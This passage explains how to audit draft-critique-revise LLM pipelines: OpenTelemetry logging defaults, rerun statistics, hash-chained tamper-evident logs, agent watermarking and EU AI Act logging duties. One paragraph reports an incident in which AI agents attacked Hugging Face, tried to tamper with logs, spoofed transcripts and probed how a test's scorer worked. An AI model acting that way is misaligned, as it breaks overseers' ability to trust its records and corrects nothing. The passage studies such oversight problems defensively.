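| Off unless the developer turns them on | Instructions, input messages, output messages |

By default, a tool that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not save the model's inputs or outputs. OpenTelemetry's reasons are that these texts are often large and sensitive, that storing them costs money, and that an operator may have to keep them under different access rules from ordinary performance data.

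With the default settings, an auditor investigating the £36 quotation could see that three calls took place, which model handled each call and how many tokens it produced. The question, the draft and the critique would be missing. A stop reason of "length" or an output count of zero could still alert the auditor to an empty review, but those fields are only recommended, so a compliant tool may omit them.

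Developers who want to record the text can attach it to the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in separate storage and saving a reference to it. The April 2026 version still listed a common format for these references as work to be done.

Even with message capture turned on, the saved messages may differ from the originals. The conventions let tools filter or truncate messages and let developers add code that edits them before the tool saves them. An operator might use such code to remove names or card numbers. If it also removed a price, an auditor could think the critic never received the price. The program should therefore mark every edit and ideally keep a hash of the original, a kind of fingerprint described below.

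The list of fields for a model call also omits the critic's parsed verdict, whether a default was used, and the text finally delivered. These belong to the application, so the developer has to add them. The conventions were still in development in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* states that the project now maintains them in a separate repository, so details may have changed.

### What can a rerun establish?

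If the text of a step is missing, an auditor may want to run the pipeline again. The output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Nilayam and colleagues ran each of their main experiments three times at temperature 0 to allow for this variation.

The variation can come from rounding. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers usually process requests from many customers together, and the size of each group can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two texts may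 then diverge.

Variation between runs can have little effect on a pipeline's final result. Zhang and colleagues ran ARGUS three times at temperature 0 on a larger set of 33 flawed studies, with about 750 model calls in each run. In 32 of the 33 cases, ARGUS either detected the flaw in all three runs or missed it in all three. The runs were less consistent on the version with no flaw, where the first run raised its false alarm about a different part of the study than the other two did. Saving a random seed does not remove the variation either, since OpenTelemetry describes a repeated seed only as making the same result more likely.

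A rerun is therefore a new sample from the same process, provided that the model and prompts are unchanged. By repeating it, an auditor can estimate how often each outcome occurs:

estimated rate = reruns with the outcome ÷ all reruns

If the auditor sends the saved prompt to the reviser 100 times and gets £36 in 12 of the replies, the customer's complaint is plausible. But the test doesn't prove that the pipeline gave this customer that answer.

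If £36 never appears in the reruns, the auditor still can't conclude that the complaint is false. An outcome that occurs 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 independent reruns, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A service that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce such an outcome about 300 times a day.

Unlike the model, the ordinary code between the stages normally gives the same result every time. If the program saved the critic's full text, an auditor can rerun the parser on it and check whether it yields the recorded verdict. Tanveer's program stores every model call on disk, so an auditor can do this without calling a model. The check tests the parsing and the arithmetic, but doesn't show what the model would do if called again.

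Nilayam and colleagues could not directly repeat an influential debate experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that the experiment used. Their own study may also be hard to check, because they released code and summary statistics but withheld the models' raw outputs to comply with the providers' terms of service. An outsider therefore can't use those outputs to resolve the mismatch between the study's damage figures and its accuracy results.

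### How can an auditor trust the record?

A complete record is weak evidence if the system under investigation could have written or altered it. The program that calls the model should therefore save each request and raw response where the model has no write permission. A model's summary of its own work can't replace this record, because the summary also needs to be checked. Song had to exclude one run of the review experiment because no raw output remained to check its findings against.

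People can edit logs too, and a chain of hashes makes their edits detectable. A hash function, written H here, turns a text of any length into a short code. Changing even one character produces a different code, and for a modern function nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. The program hashes each record together with the previous hash:

- h1 = H(draft record)
- h2 = H(h1, critique record)
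- h3 = H(h2, revision record)

If someone rewrites the critique, its record no longer matches h2. Replacing h2 as well breaks the match with h3. Linking each run to the previous one protects the whole log in the same way, so nobody can remove a run from the middle without being detected.

An operator who controls the entire log can rewrite the critique and then recalculate every hash after it. To make such changes detectable, the program can send the latest hash to an independent organisation at regular intervals. The organisation keeps a dated copy and does not need to see any of the text. An auditor can later compare the operator's chain with that copy. Changes made before the hash was sent would still go unnoticed, so the intervals should be short.

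These measures protect the record from the moment of capture, but they don't prove that its content is true or complete. In Tanveer's first run, an intact hash chain could have preserved hundreds of "ACCEPT" entries without revealing that some of the reviews were empty. The hashes will also match if a critique is wrong or if the program never saved the failed attempts.

Investigators met several of these difficulties after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The copy published by Redwood Research covers events from June 26, but Greenblatt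 (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that OpenAI had defined the incident as starting on July 7. Greenblatt adds that the agents tried to tamper with logs. A secondhand account, noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, which would make it unsafe to trust any single transcript without checking it. The investigators concluded only that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how a test's scorer worked. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation, including how the agents' reasoning developed and whether training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

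### Can an auditor work from the final text alone?

Sometimes the auditor has no log, for example because a user copied an answer into an email or an operator refuses to release its records. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting some of the missing information into the text itself.

Their method is a form of watermarking. Each agent has a secret key, and while it writes, the program uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely than they would otherwise be. The favoured tokens change with the preceding text, so a reader sees nothing unusual. An auditor with a register of all the keys then works through the text in three steps:

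1. Score every token against every agent's key, and average the scores over windows of 64 tokens.
2. Look for places where the leading agent's advantage over the others shifts, which suggest that a new agent took over.
3. Assign each stretch of text to the agent whose key fits it best.

In tests on conversations among four to six agents, all using the same Llama model, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. A language model given only the text and the number of agents got 19% to 32% right. Existing watermarks came much closer when each agent had its own key. With four agents, the best was only about three points behind, so most of the benefit comes from giving agents separate keys. The method's watermark had no clear effect on accuracy in two sets of arithmetic problems.

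If the record of a run lacks the agents' names, recovering them later restores only part of its value for diagnosing failures. Nian and colleagues removed the names from failed runs in Who&When and had a model identify the agent responsible for each failure. Its best score fell from 54% to 4% without the names and rose to 24% with the recovered names. Recovering the names raised the best score for identifying the faulty step only from 10% to 15%.

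The method works only if every agent applies its key and someone trustworthy holds the register. Developers who rent a commercial model usually can't adjust its token probabilities as the method requires. Rewriting also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five points, and so did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. The researchers did not test whether someone could forge another agent's signal.

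A draft, critique and revision pipeline raises a more basic difficulty because it delivers only the reviser's text. In the main experiment, each text joined together what all the agents wrote, so every agent's words were present. Sentences the reviser copied word for word from the draft might still carry the drafter's signal, although the study does not test this. A critique that the reviser read but did not quote would leave no signal. Even from a perfect result, the auditor would learn only which stage wrote each sentence, not what that stage had received or why the answer changed.

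### What does EU law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, or as a safety component in certain regulated products. A pipeline that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, but one that calculates ticket prices would not.

Three articles set out the main duties:

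- **Article 12:** a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 19:** the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
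- **Article 26:** the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has the same duty for the logs under its control.

None of these articles mentions prompts, drafts or critiques. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and these include the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for other high-risk systems, so an operator could argue that it need only record when the critic rejected a draft and that the reviser then ran.

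Article 12 can also reasonably be read to require logging the reasons the critic approved. If the critic's job is to catch unfair reasons for rejecting applicants, a log that omits the reasons it approved will not help anyone identify the risk that the article addresses. This reading fits the article's purpose better, but the wording does not clearly require it. An operator that wants an auditable pipeline should not rely on the legal minimum to decide what to record.

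The logging duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for those uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

An outside auditor also needs access to the logs that are kept. Under Article 21, a national authority can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request. These articles give customers and independent researchers no such right, so a private auditor would normally need a contract with the operator.

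### How much text should an operator keep?

The argument for saving the full text of every run is that nobody knows in advance which run will matter. An operator that keeps the text of a random 1% of runs can estimate how often the critic approves wrong drafts. But if an applicant contests a rejection, there is a 99% chance that the text of that run wasn't saved, and a rerun can only show what the pipeline tends to do.

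Full capture also stores a lot of personal information, often more than once. The user's question appears in the prompts of the drafter, the critic and the reviser. The draft appears once as an output and twice more in later prompts. If an applicant mentions an illness, the trace may therefore record it several times. The critique could also add a new guess about the applicant's health that is left out of the final answer, so the applicant never sees it.

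The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. Under this principle, called data minimisation, an operator can keep detailed logs but needs a better reason than that they may be useful one day. This obligation still applies alongside the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, because Articles 19 and 26 allow exceptions under data protection law.

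To reduce the conflict, operators can save each text once and store a reference to it wherever a prompt reuses it, so that deleting the text once removes it from every record. They can also keep the texts apart from routine performance data, limit who can read them and delete them after a fixed period, while keeping the stop reasons, versions and parsing results for longer.

If the chain of hashes includes a hash of each text instead of the text itself, the remaining records can still be verified after a text is deleted. The program should add a long random value to each text before hashing it and delete that value along with the text. Otherwise, someone could recover a short answer such as "£36" by hashing likely prices until one matched.

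For a low-stakes service, the technical fields and a random sample of full texts are probably enough. If a pipeline helps decide who gets a job or a loan, the person affected may need the exact texts to challenge the result. The operator therefore has good reason to store the text from every stage, under strict access controls, until the complaint deadline has passed.
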